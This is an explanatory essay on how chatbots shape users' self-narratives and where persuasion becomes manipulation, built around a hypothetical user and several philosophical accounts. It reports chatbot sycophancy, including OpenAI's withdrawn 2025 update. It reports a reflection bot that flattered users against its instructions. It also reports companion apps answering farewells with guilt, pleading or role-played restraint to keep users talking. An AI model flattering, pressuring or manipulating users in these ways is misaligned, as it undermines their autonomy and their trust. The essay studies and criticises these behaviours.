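# Chatbots and the stories people tell about themselves: self-exploration, persuasion and manipulation

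## Persuasion, self-narratives and how chatbots form their replies

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. People use current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write code and draft letters. They also ask chatbots about their own lives, including whether they chose the wrong career, why their relationships end and what sort of person they are. The replies can change how people describe themselves, what they value and how they interpret their past.

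Persuasion means influencing, through communication, what a person believes, values or does. It covers a doctor's good advice as well as a con artist's pitch. Manipulation is a narrower term for wrongful influence that uses neither force nor honest reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. In self-exploration, a person examines, tests or tries out descriptions of themselves to understand who they are or shape who they become.

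Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Work and careers made up 26% of those requests, just behind health at 27%. The classifier looked for questions such as "Should I…?", so the count may miss people who describe themselves to a chatbot without asking it for a decision.

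### Facts, interpretations and stories

Dana, a hypothetical employee, wanted a promotion that her company has just given to someone else. That evening she types "I always give up" to a chatbot.

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) distinguishes between self-knowledge, self-understanding and self-narratives. Self-knowledge is factual information about oneself. Dana knows that she applied for the post, that she never asked her manager why she didn't get it, and that she dropped an evening course halfway through two years ago. Self-understanding is the interpretation of such facts. Dana takes the course and the promotion as signs that she lacks staying power, though a dull course and a strong rival would explain them just as well. A self-narrative is the story a person constructs about who they have been, are and are becoming. Dana's sentence "I always give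 up" is a very short one. The word "always" presents the course and the promotion as part of a pattern and implies that the pattern will continue.

Osler treats facts, interpretations and stories as interdependent, since stories rest on the other two and also influence which facts a person notices. One of Osler's own self-narratives is about trying to be a better sister to two siblings, which guides what she does as well as describing it. Someone who thinks of herself that way rings her brother on a free weekend and feels ashamed of forgetting a birthday, and each call becomes a new fact for the story. Dana's story reinforces itself in the same way. If she is a person who gives up, there is little point in applying next year, and not applying then becomes more evidence for the story. It matters who helps write a self-narrative because a mistaken one keeps affecting what a person does, whereas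 a mistake about the date of a holiday mostly doesn't.

It does not follow that a happier story makes a happier life. Psychologists who study life stories distinguish those in which something bad leads to something good from those in which a good situation sours. People who tell more of the first kind tend to report higher well-being, but researchers do not know which causes which. (Whether a self-narrative describes a self that was already there, or partly makes one, is an older philosophical dispute, and Osler stays neutral on it.)

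Much of the research on AI and the self does not look at stories. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorted them by how they framed the self, with several labels allowed per paper. The most common framing was psychological needs and abilities, such as confidence in one's own skills, with 59 papers, and the least common was life stories, with 30. Experimenters often measure self-concept, meaning the traits, abilities and values that people ascribe to themselves, usually by questionnaire. A questionnaire can show that Dana rates her persistence higher after a conversation than before it, but not what she now thinks happened at work.

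### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A chatbot is built on a large language model, whose training begins with prediction. Developers give the model books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust it until it predicts well how each text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that this takes more than grammar. In one of its examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. A model at this stage can already serve as a crude chatbot. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it continues with what such a character would plausibly write. But people have answered sentences like Dana's with careful questions, pep talks and horoscopes, and prediction alone does not determine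 which of these she gets.

The next stage of training narrows the range. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and changing their weights changes the model's behaviour. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began to withdraw the update after three days because the model had become too eager to please, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that such clicks can favour agreeable replies.

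Human opinion is only one source of these scores. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two answers to each of a set of artificial scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

Marks and colleagues argue that all this training refines a character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. When developers reward a reply, the model shifts towards the sort of character who would give that reply, and the shift can show up in very different conversations. If they are right, a company that rewards flattery about users' poems may also get a model that flatters users about their personalities.

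Training is over by the time Dana types anything, but the provider, the company that trains, configures and can alter the chatbot, still influences the reply. (Where one company builds an app on another's model, the two share this role.) Its main tool is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks OpenAI's own firm rules above conflicting instructions from app developers and users, but lets either group change the default tone and style. New instructions take effect quickly. During the April 2025 episode, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, before restoring the old model.

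A provider's written intentions are also weak evidence of what Dana will actually read, because a chatbot may not follow them. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation between participants and a chatbot that guided them in reflecting on their careers, a situation close to Dana's. The chatbot followed rules that anyone can check, such as a limit on reply length. But although it was instructed to avoid flattery and offer gentle challenge, it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

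A chatbot may have an assigned personality in addition to its instructions. In December 2025, ChatGPT users could pick from seven base styles, including Professional, Friendly and Cynical, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. People who sign up for Replika, an AI companion (a chatbot offered as a friend or partner), choose its gender. In ChatGPT, a saved preference for serious answers can tone down a chosen personality, according to OpenAI's help pages.

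That saved preference is an example of memory, the last ingredient. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and condenses them into notes for later chats. Users can read a summary of the notes and correct it. In OpenAI's example, a user asked about flash equipment for underwater photography. ChatGPT produced a generic shopping list without memory, but when it had memory it named the part that fitted the user's camera and housing.

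The same can happen with a trait instead of the camera. If the notes record that Dana tends to give up on things, tonight's reply can treat that as settled, and she may mistake her own remark from last spring for an independent observation. OpenAI built the system to keep its notes current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once the trip is over. But a trait like "gives up easily" has no end date, so nothing obvious would prompt a revision unless Dana looks at the summary and objects.

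When Dana presses enter, the software combines the instructions, the personality setting, the notes and the conversation so far into one long text, and the model continues it. She usually sees only her own messages and the replies.

### A diary, a friend and a chatbot

People often find out what they think by putting it into words, so writing in a diary can help Dana even though the diary adds nothing to what she writes. She could write "I always give up" forty nights in a row without being challenged.

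Friends and relatives do resist stories that don't match what they know. Osler's sister would confirm a story in which Osler was a bossy elder sister but doubt one in which she was quiet. Her sister can do this because she was there and doesn't rely on Osler's account. People with this standing can also do harm. Relatives can harp on childhood mistakes until an adult struggles to see past them, and a malicious partner can discourage every story in which the other person copes alone.

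A chatbot is always available, like a diary, and it replies, like a friend. Osler imagines telling Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work and getting a reply about how brave she was, a reading she might not have reached by herself. A chatbot's replies also change how it feels to be asked a question. Nepal and colleagues write that a journaling form poses a question "without being anyone", so nothing happens if the person answers vaguely or skips ahead. A chatbot appears to wait for an answer, and declining to give one feels like declining a person. They draw on decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers and tried to make a good impression on them, often while denying it.

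But the chatbot was not there, and unless Dana gives it other records, the only evidence it has of her persistence is what she has typed, tonight or earlier. When it agrees with her, its agreement is based on her own account. Osler worries that users may defer to a chatbot's reading of their lives because it seems to be both a sort of person and an impartial instrument. Osler also worries that users may have too much control, steering the chatbot by what they disclose and how they phrase things until it confirms the story they prefer. Both can happen in a single conversation if Dana leads the chatbot to an answer and then trusts that answer as if it had come from an independent source.

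Unlike a diary, a chatbot has a developer that can change overnight how it responds to what people tell it. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responded to its users with one update, and changed it back within days.

### Three replies to Dana

Suppose that Dana's message could draw any of three replies.

In Reply A, the chatbot asks her for evidence on both sides: what she has given up on, what she has finished, and what she knows about why someone else got the promotion. It leaves the conclusion to her.

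Reply B delivers a verdict at once, with complete confidence: Dana is a free spirit, and offices stifle her.

Reply C gives the same verdict in the same tone, and adds that the chatbot understands her better than her colleagues do. Its provider has tuned this chatbot to increase the time people spend on it.

Products like C's have existed for years. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a second model to score how engaging a social chatbot's candidate replies were, using signals collected automatically from users' behaviour on the Chai Research platform. The system discarded low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this increased average conversation length by up to 70% and retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%. Such a score rewards an accurate description of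 the user only to the extent that accuracy keeps people talking. OpenAI, by contrast, has publicly committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them.

Most readers will probably rank reply A best, B second and C worst. That ranking may well be right, but it is harder to explain why. Reply A influences Dana too, because asking for counterexamples hints that "always" is an exaggeration. If she really does abandon most things she starts, a blunt friend might help her more. Reply B could be true, since some people are unhappy in offices, and a stranger's guess sometimes puts into words what they had half noticed. But four words are not enough grounds for B's description of her character, and B replaces one self-narrative with another without addressing any of the underlying facts. This matters in practice, because if Dana sees herself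 as someone who gives up, she stays in her job and does not apply again, while if she sees herself as a free spirit, she may resign.

Reply C differs from B in both its extra sentence and the commercial tuning behind it. Anyone who thinks C is worse should be able to say which difference makes it worse. Would C's words be harmless if they came from a provider with no interest in how long Dana stays? Would B become manipulative if it came unchanged from C's product?

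Philosophers have given different accounts of which replies help Dana explore herself, which manipulate her, and why. Some focus on how the words affect her reasoning, others on what the provider wants, what she would approve of on reflection, or whether the partner who helps tell her story is honest.

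## The view that manipulation is influence that goes around a person's reasoning

Many philosophers think that a manipulator changes what people think or do in a way that bypasses their reasoning, so people have trouble noticing if something is wrong with the new belief. When a friend tells Dana to apply again because two managers retire next year, she can check whether they are retiring and whether she would want either job. An advertisement that surrounds a car with youth and sex appeal gives her no comparable reason to check, and these philosophers look for manipulation in cases like this.

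The view has several strengths. It explains why manipulation can wrong people who end up better off. If a reply tricked Dana into reapplying and she got the job, most people would still think she deserved a straight answer. The view also lets an outsider judge a reply by reading it, without knowing the company's plans or how Dana's life will look in five years. And it suits self-narratives especially well, because an error that gets past Dana's reasoning once can reinforce itself for years.

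Going around a person's reasoning can't mean switching it off, because the view would then cover hardly any manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, makes this point by comparing examples. Subliminal advertising and hypnosis would bypass deliberation entirely if they worked as well as people imagine, whereas the targets of guilt trips and exaggeration still deliberate, but do it badly.

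### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. The weaknesses include common quirks of judgement. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

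Secrecy matters here because people can correct for an influence they know about. Dana can discount her brother's praise for her current job if she knows that he wants her to stay in town. If she doesn't know, his wish affects her decision without her having a chance to weigh it.

The secrecy test gives a mixed result for reply B, the confident "free spirit" verdict. Dana can see the sentence itself, but she may not notice that its confidence is persuading her, since the reply contains no evidence that could, or that a flattering explanation is unusually welcome on the evening she lost a promotion. She could notice both by rereading the exchange, in which the chatbot had four words to go on. Whether she could do so "easily" depends on how upset she is and how much she already trusts the chatbot, so the same reply could be manipulative for one reader and not for another.

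A bigger difficulty is that a good deal of manipulation happens in the open. Teenagers who nag for a phone, or press a friend to smoke, make no secret of what they want. An AI companion that answered "goodbye" with "You always leave people, and now you're leaving me" would be just as open, and it would hand the user an unkind story about herself into the bargain. Defenders of the secrecy test can reply that someone who sees the pressure and yields has either acted on a bad reason or had no real choice, and that neither is manipulation. This keeps the definition tidy at the cost of excluding cases that most people would call typical. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be secret, which takes care of false friends but not of nagging. (Whether knowing about an influence actually weakens it is a question for experiments.)

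### Beliefs, desires and feelings that fall short

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed an account that does without secrecy. People try to keep their beliefs, desires and emotions up to certain standards, and to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short:

- Beliefs should be true. A swindler who poses as a police officer to get at someone's savings attacks this standard directly.
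- Attention should go to what is true and relevant. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage largely by drawing attention to things that prove nothing, such as a misplaced handkerchief.
- Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Temptation works against this.
- Emotions should fit the situation, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when disappointment would be enough, Paul is manipulating Peter.

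This account is a better fit for open manipulation, such as temptation and sulking. Nagging is still hard to explain, because someone who gives in to it needn't have a false belief or an unfitting feeling. Noggle has since extended the account, which he restates in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The extended version also counts yielding to pressure as a mistake, because the person acts against her own judgement of what is best. Not everyone accepts that pressure works this way.

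Noggle also has a good answer to the worry that therapists and warm friends would count as manipulators under this view. Suppose a therapist asks Dana to picture the night she left her evening course and to describe leaving as a decision instead of a defeat. Dana learns no new facts, but the therapist has influenced her feelings and attention. If all such influence went around reasoning, much of therapy would be manipulation.

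But emotions can be fitting or unfitting, much as beliefs can be true or false, and fitting ones help people reason by drawing their attention to what deserves it, as fear does with an approaching tornado. On the night of the promotion, shame makes Dana dwell on the course she abandoned and overlook whatever she has finished. A reply that eases the shame may help her take both into account. Noggle calls this sort of help "non-rational counselling". One of his examples is a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves.

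Noggle admits that there is no procedure for settling which feeling fits a situation, and that reasonable people disagree about whether an event calls for anger or mere annoyance. He therefore uses the manipulator's own standards. Just as a liar asserts what the liar believes to be false, a manipulator tries to move people away from what the manipulator thinks would be ideal for them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, credits this definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. Noggle accepts the odd consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse.

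This account runs into a serious problem with chatbots. Applying it to reply B requires knowing what the speaker thinks of Dana's situation. If the model has no opinion about whether relief or disappointment suits her, it can't be trying to lead her away from the right one. The provider may have opinions about flattery in general, but it has none about Dana. Reply B would then not count as manipulation, simply because neither the model nor the provider had a view about what she should feel.

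Some philosophers drop the speaker's standards and ask whether the beliefs and feelings really are faulty. Then B looks bad, because it turns Dana's attention away from a question she could still put to her manager and towards a temperament that nobody has established. The price is having to say what the correct standards are. (Klenk, who argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that Noggle's approach fails where it matters most, thinks that manipulators need only be careless about whether they give people good reasons.)

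### A definition written for AI

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) avoid having to work out what a chatbot intended by looking at what its output is likely to do. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Susser is a co-author. They call output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to change these things by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the independence or quality of people's decisions.

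They also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. An AI may give someone excellent reasons to eat better and set off an eating disorder, a terrible outcome that involves no manipulation. Reply A could likewise lead Dana, through good reasoning, to apply again and face a second humiliating rejection. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even when the outcome is good.

The team then identified six mechanisms by which AI persuades and ranked them by how likely each is to cause harm through the process of persuasion itself.

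| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk | Invented example for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise | Higher | "My analysis of your personality is conclusive" |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, setting "us" against "them" | Higher | "People in offices will never get you" |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaking as "I", simulated feelings | Intermediate | "It hurts me to see you overlooked" |
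| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreement | Intermediate | "What an honest thing to say" |
| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate | A list of only the things she dropped |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to preferences | Lower | A mention of her evening course |

Personalisation ranks last because tailoring an argument to a person can simply be helpful. It also makes the other mechanisms more effective. Fearmongering, for example, works better when the chatbot has information about the person's fears. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is inexact.

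Reply B does worse under this account than under the other two. It is likely to change how Dana sees herself, its confidence amounts to fake expertise, and she will make a worse decision if she acts on it instead of finding out what happened at work. But this verdict depends heavily on how likely the reply is to influence her. If most people in Dana's position would laugh it off, it would pass, and we can't tell whether they would just by reading it. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client about her body in the same session.

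Judging replies one at a time is also not always enough. The same researchers note that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. Forty replies could each lean slightly towards the free spirit and still seem acceptable when read alone.

### Two true stories from the same life

A chatbot seldom needs to lie to shape the story a person tells about themselves. Suppose that over the past year Dana has told the chatbot about her course and the promotion, and also about a choir she left, a half-marathon she finished, a flat she renovated and a friend she has kept since school. Without saying anything false, the chatbot could portray her as a quitter by recalling the course, the choir and the promotion, or as someone who sticks with what she cares about by recalling the run, the flat and the friend.

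Every reply has to leave things out, but that doesn't excuse every choice of what to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a packed subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't justify a man using the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

Dana's "I always give up" is a generalisation, and the half-marathon she finished counts against it. Under Noggle's standard for attention, a chatbot that knows about the run but cites only the choir is leading her astray, even though what it says about the choir is true.

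Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a harder case, which the paper calls "rational manipulation". A speaker believes something for good reasons, knows a true fact that might wrongly talk the listener out of it, and leaves the fact out so as not to mislead. A chatbot might leave out the dropped course, for example, because Dana would make too much of it tonight. By Noggle's 1996 standard this needn't be manipulation, since the speaker is trying to guide the listener towards the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues count leaving out relevant information as cherry-picking, so their answer would depend on whether the course is relevant. One reason to mention it anyway is that Dana would otherwise never learn that the chatbot had judged her unable to handle a fact about her own life.

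Relevance becomes a deeper problem once Dana stops asking whether she always gives up and asks what leaving the course meant. Perhaps the teacher was dull, or perhaps Dana had begun to suspect that she didn't want the career the course led to. If her story is about staying power, the dull teacher is an excuse and her doubts about the career hardly matter, but those doubts are central if the story is about finding out what she wants. Advice to attend to what is relevant doesn't help her choose between these stories, because people need some idea of the story before they can tell what is relevant to it. The view that manipulation goes around reasoning therefore works better for facts about oneself than for interpretations and stories. It can still rule out a story that rests on a falsehood, or one that Dana would believe only while she forgot the half-marathon.

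### Mistakes about who is speaking

People can also be wrong about the source of a reply. In an essay that received an honourable mention in the 2024 National Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, Marchegiani argues that people who mistake a chatbot for a human lose some of their autonomy. Marchegiani uses two tests of whether a false belief matters.

On one test, a mistaken belief matters if it keeps people from doing what they mean to do. A traveller who boards the Cambridge train thinking that it goes to Oxford isn't doing what she intended. If the train does go to Oxford and she is wrong only about where it goes next, her mistake doesn't matter. On the other test, which comes from a British court ruling on informed consent, a mistake matters if a reasonable person in the same position would want the correct information before deciding. A parent who sends taxi money to a fraudster texting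 "Hi mum" is making a mistake that matters on both tests. Marchegiani thinks that using a chatbot without disclosing it is a "hi fellow human" version of this scam.

Some of the evidence for this comes from a 2019 sales experiment by Luo and colleagues. Chatbots that customers took for people sold as much as experienced staff, but sales fell by 80% when customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they evidently cared about the difference. The experiment doesn't show that the deceived customers bought things they shouldn't have, and people had far less experience of chatbots in 2019. Marchegiani's other main example is weaker. A customer is polite to a support chatbot because she thinks it is a person whose feelings she might hurt. But people are polite even to what they know is a computer, so the false belief may not be the cause of her politeness.

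Dana knows that she is typing to a chatbot. She is more likely to make the mistake that Osler worries about and treat it as a neutral observer. That mistake also matters on both tests, because she wants a second opinion, and a reasonable person would want to know that she hasn't got one before she resigns. How much it matters depends on the reply, though. Reply A's questions would be nearly as useful from anyone, but "you're a free spirit" is only worth as much as the judgement behind it.

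The philosopher Sarah Buss has argued that deceived and manipulated people still make their own choices, so they mostly don't lose their autonomy. Those who think deception and manipulation do undermine autonomy reply that a false belief can stop people from achieving what they chose, even when the choice was their own. This seems right for Dana. If she resigns because she wrongly thinks an impartial observer has assessed her, she makes the decision herself but fails to do what she set out to do, which was to act on independent advice, so her autonomy suffers with respect to that decision. It doesn't follow that anyone manipulated her, because she may have already believed the chatbot was neutral when she began talking to it. The case for manipulation is stronger if the chatbot's replies encouraged that belief.

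Chatbots can also influence people who have no false beliefs about what chatbots are. Neuroscience News reports a study that describes users as pretending that AI characters are trusted companions while knowing they aren't. One of the researchers, Roberts, warns that such characters may still persuade people of false or unethical things. People similarly pick up wrong ideas about history from films they know are fiction.

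A ban on human-like manners would also have drawbacks. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) found that some ethicists blame human-like cues for false beliefs and overreliance, while others think the same cues may support autonomy and help people form an identity.

### What this means for Dana's replies

Reply A does well on all three accounts. Its questions steer Dana towards evidence that bears on "always", and she can see that they are steering her. But it may have chosen the wrong subject. It treats her remark as a claim to test, when she may only have wanted to say that she was miserable, and standards for good reasoning don't determine which conversation she ought to be having.

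Reply C is worse than B solely because of its wording, and it would be manipulative even from a provider with nothing to gain. The chatbot barely knows Dana and has never met her colleagues, so it has no basis for claiming to understand her better than they do. This claim also encourages her to discount the people who have watched her work and could correct the story. The reply combines fake expertise with setting "us" against "them", which are both in the higher-risk group on El-Sayed and colleagues' map.

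The commercial tuning behind C is harder to classify. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it does not affect whether a given text is manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could count it as manipulative, because Dana cannot easily discover from the conversation that the provider has tuned the replies to keep her typing. In that case, reply B might become manipulative if C's product delivered it word for word, even though Dana would read the same sentence with the same evidence and only the provider's aim would differ.

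## The view that the provider's aims and control decide

If two companies with different aims can send Dana the same sentence, it is natural to ask who sent it and why. People asked this about software long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In the 1990s the psychologist B. J. Fogg began to study computers as persuaders. He defined persuasive technology as interactive technology that its makers design to change people's attitudes or behaviour. A watch that congratulates its owner on walking 10,000 steps fits this definition. Cars changed where Americans live, but they aren't persuasive technology because nobody invented them for that purpose.

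### Rules for designers

Fogg defined persuasion to exclude coercion and deception, which leaves open what else designers should avoid. In 1999, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed principles for judging a persuader's motives, methods and results separately. Suppose three people each urge a stranger to eat more fruit. One cares about his health, another's family owns a farm, and the third hopes he will bite into something rotten. Most people would praise the first and condemn the third, even though all three want him to do the same thing. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander treat the second person's motive as neutral, so more depends on how that person persuades and what happens as a result.

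By this standard, the provider of reply C isn't wrong to want to make money and is closer to the farmer than to the poisoner, but its methods are harder to defend. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander forbid misinforming people even for their own good. This rules out a bathroom scale that under-reports a teenager's weight to protect her from an eating disorder, and a chatbot that claims to understand Dana better than her colleagues do. They also say designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes. An honest label on reply C ("we send this because people who get it keep typing") would probably ruin its effect. They allow an exception when disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal, and a company that thinks it is cheering people up could easily claim that exception.

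Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's golden rule is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves. The rule restrains a developer who would hate a machine to redescribe her character on a bad evening, but not one who would enjoy it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander partly fix this by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose rules without knowing who they would turn out to be. A developer has to be more careful if she might turn out to be Dana, who is upset and has one more reason to think badly of herself.

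The philosopher Andreas Spahn later treated persuasive technology as communication between designers and users, and applied discourse ethics to it. Discourse ethics, which comes largely from Jürgen Habermas, holds that speakers imply that what they say is true, sincere and appropriate, and that listeners may challenge them on each point. Speakers who want listeners to agree for good reasons have to answer these challenges, while those who only want an effect can ignore them. Spahn places persuasion between convincing people and manipulating them. One guideline he derives is that persuasion should ideally aim to make itself unnecessary. By this guideline, a running app should ideally teach people to love running so that they no longer need the app, but C's provider has tuned its product to avoid losing any users. If Dana challenges reply C's claim that offices stifle her, she will get another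 fluent paragraph, but the people who decided what the system should reward aren't in the conversation to answer her.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives this concern with aims a more exact form. On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively if two things are true:

- They use some method to get someone to do, think or feel something.
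- They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The method may reveal good reasons by luck. A car salesman who uses whatever line works is acting manipulatively even towards the customer who happens to respond to a true remark about fuel economy. Nor does carelessness mean sloppiness, since a company can test an advertisement for months and still be indifferent to whether it gives anyone a reason to buy. (Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" to avoid this misunderstanding.)

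One of Klenk's examples is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. These are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them whether or not the reminders revealed a reason to meditate, perhaps because they get people to open the app more often.

Another example involves a self-narrative. Zaire, who works in online marketing, hasn't planned on having children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how and why advertisers target women her age, but she begins to doubt her choice anyway. If manipulation has to be hidden, the advertisers aren't manipulating her, because she sees what they are doing. Klenk thinks this is backwards, because whether advertisers manipulate should depend on what they do, not on how alert their targets are. The secrecy test also encourages governments to tell the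 public to be more careful instead of regulating advertisers.

Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents who distract a toddler from a biscuit act manipulatively in this sense, and usually do nothing wrong. Most people, though, use the word only for wrongful influence. For them, the account picks out possible cases of manipulation, and they need a further argument to show that the indifference is wrong. That argument is fairly easy to make in Dana's case, because she is an adult who can weigh reasons, she asked about her own character, and she may resign because of the answer.

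### Whether something without intentions can manipulate

A common objection to calling chatbots manipulative is that manipulation requires intention and software has none. A partial reply is that companies do have intentions. But a company can mislead people without intending to. For example, some websites automatically test several versions of a page and keep whichever sells most. The owner wants only sales, but the winning page may trick customers.

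Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, deals with such cases by replacing intentions with functions. A "watch next video" prompt has the function of keeping people watching, whatever anyone was thinking when they built it. The same analysis works for sentences. The system that Irvine and colleagues built for Chai chose among draft replies by how engaging they were likely to be. If it had drafted all three replies to Dana and sent C, the explanation would be that replies like C keep people talking. Whether Dana really is a free spirit would have played no part in the selection, so the reply would be indifferent to reasons even though the model wanted nothing. (Klenk described systems that optimise for influence as a possible future development, but Irvine and colleagues had already published theirs in 2023.)

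This answer might count every chatbot reply as manipulative, including A's, because predicting text, the first stage of a language model's training, isn't aimed at revealing reasons to anyone. Klenk admits this risk and agrees that such a result would be useless, because it would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. A natural way to avoid it is to consider the later training and the instructions too. If a provider rewards replies that bring out relevant evidence, A's questions are there partly because they help people see reasons. But most providers reward several things at once, so real products will vary in how indifferent they are, and Klenk's definition doesn't allow for degrees.

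Klenk also suggests a test that outsiders could run, comparing a system's reply with the one it would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For Dana, that second reply would be something like A, and both B and C fall well short of it. But outsiders can't tell from the gap alone what caused it, because a provider that worked hard on honesty and failed could leave the same gap as one that never tried.

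### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

A user who says goodbye has just said she wants to leave, so this is a good moment to test whether a product respects that. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

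De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular companion apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the users. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a stock farewell, and the team repeated this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, offered something to stay for or ignored the farewell. Such answers followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. Every conversation was a simulated user's first with the companion, so the rates for people who have used an app for months could be quite different.

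To measure the effect on people, the team had 1,161 American adults, recruited online, chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a farewell, received one of six answers at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
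| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play, and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The "one more thing" message kept people chatting by making them curious, while the others made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative answer, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths were polite about it. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". A second experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend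 on a long relationship.

In a final experiment, people read these exchanges and judged the company behind them. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral ending. The arm-grabbing and the begging made them much more inclined to give up the app, but "one more thing", the most effective tactic, did not. A company that watches only usage and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep it.

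On Klenk's account, an app that says "before you go, one more thing" is manipulative if it sends the line because it delays people and would send it even with nothing to add, however harmless the line sounds. A friend who says the same thing after suddenly remembering some news is different, because the friend has something to tell.

These experiments measured minutes and messages. They don't show that anyone left with a different view of themselves.

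### Clingy companions that nobody ordered

The audit gives only limited support to the view that providers' aims are to blame. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time, so its clean record fits the idea that aims matter, but it is only one app. Chai, which is documented to have trained for engagement, had the lowest rate among the other five. Character.ai hosts characters that its users create, including one named "possessive boyfriend", so some of the clinginess may be what those users asked for. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training.

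In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) discuss eighteen potentially harmful traits and propose possible causes and effects for the main ones, as hypotheses for others to test. One trait is "attachment anxiety", in which a companion acts needy or jealous. Commercial pressure to keep users engaged could cause it, but so could training data full of jealous lovers, or too little time for testing before release.

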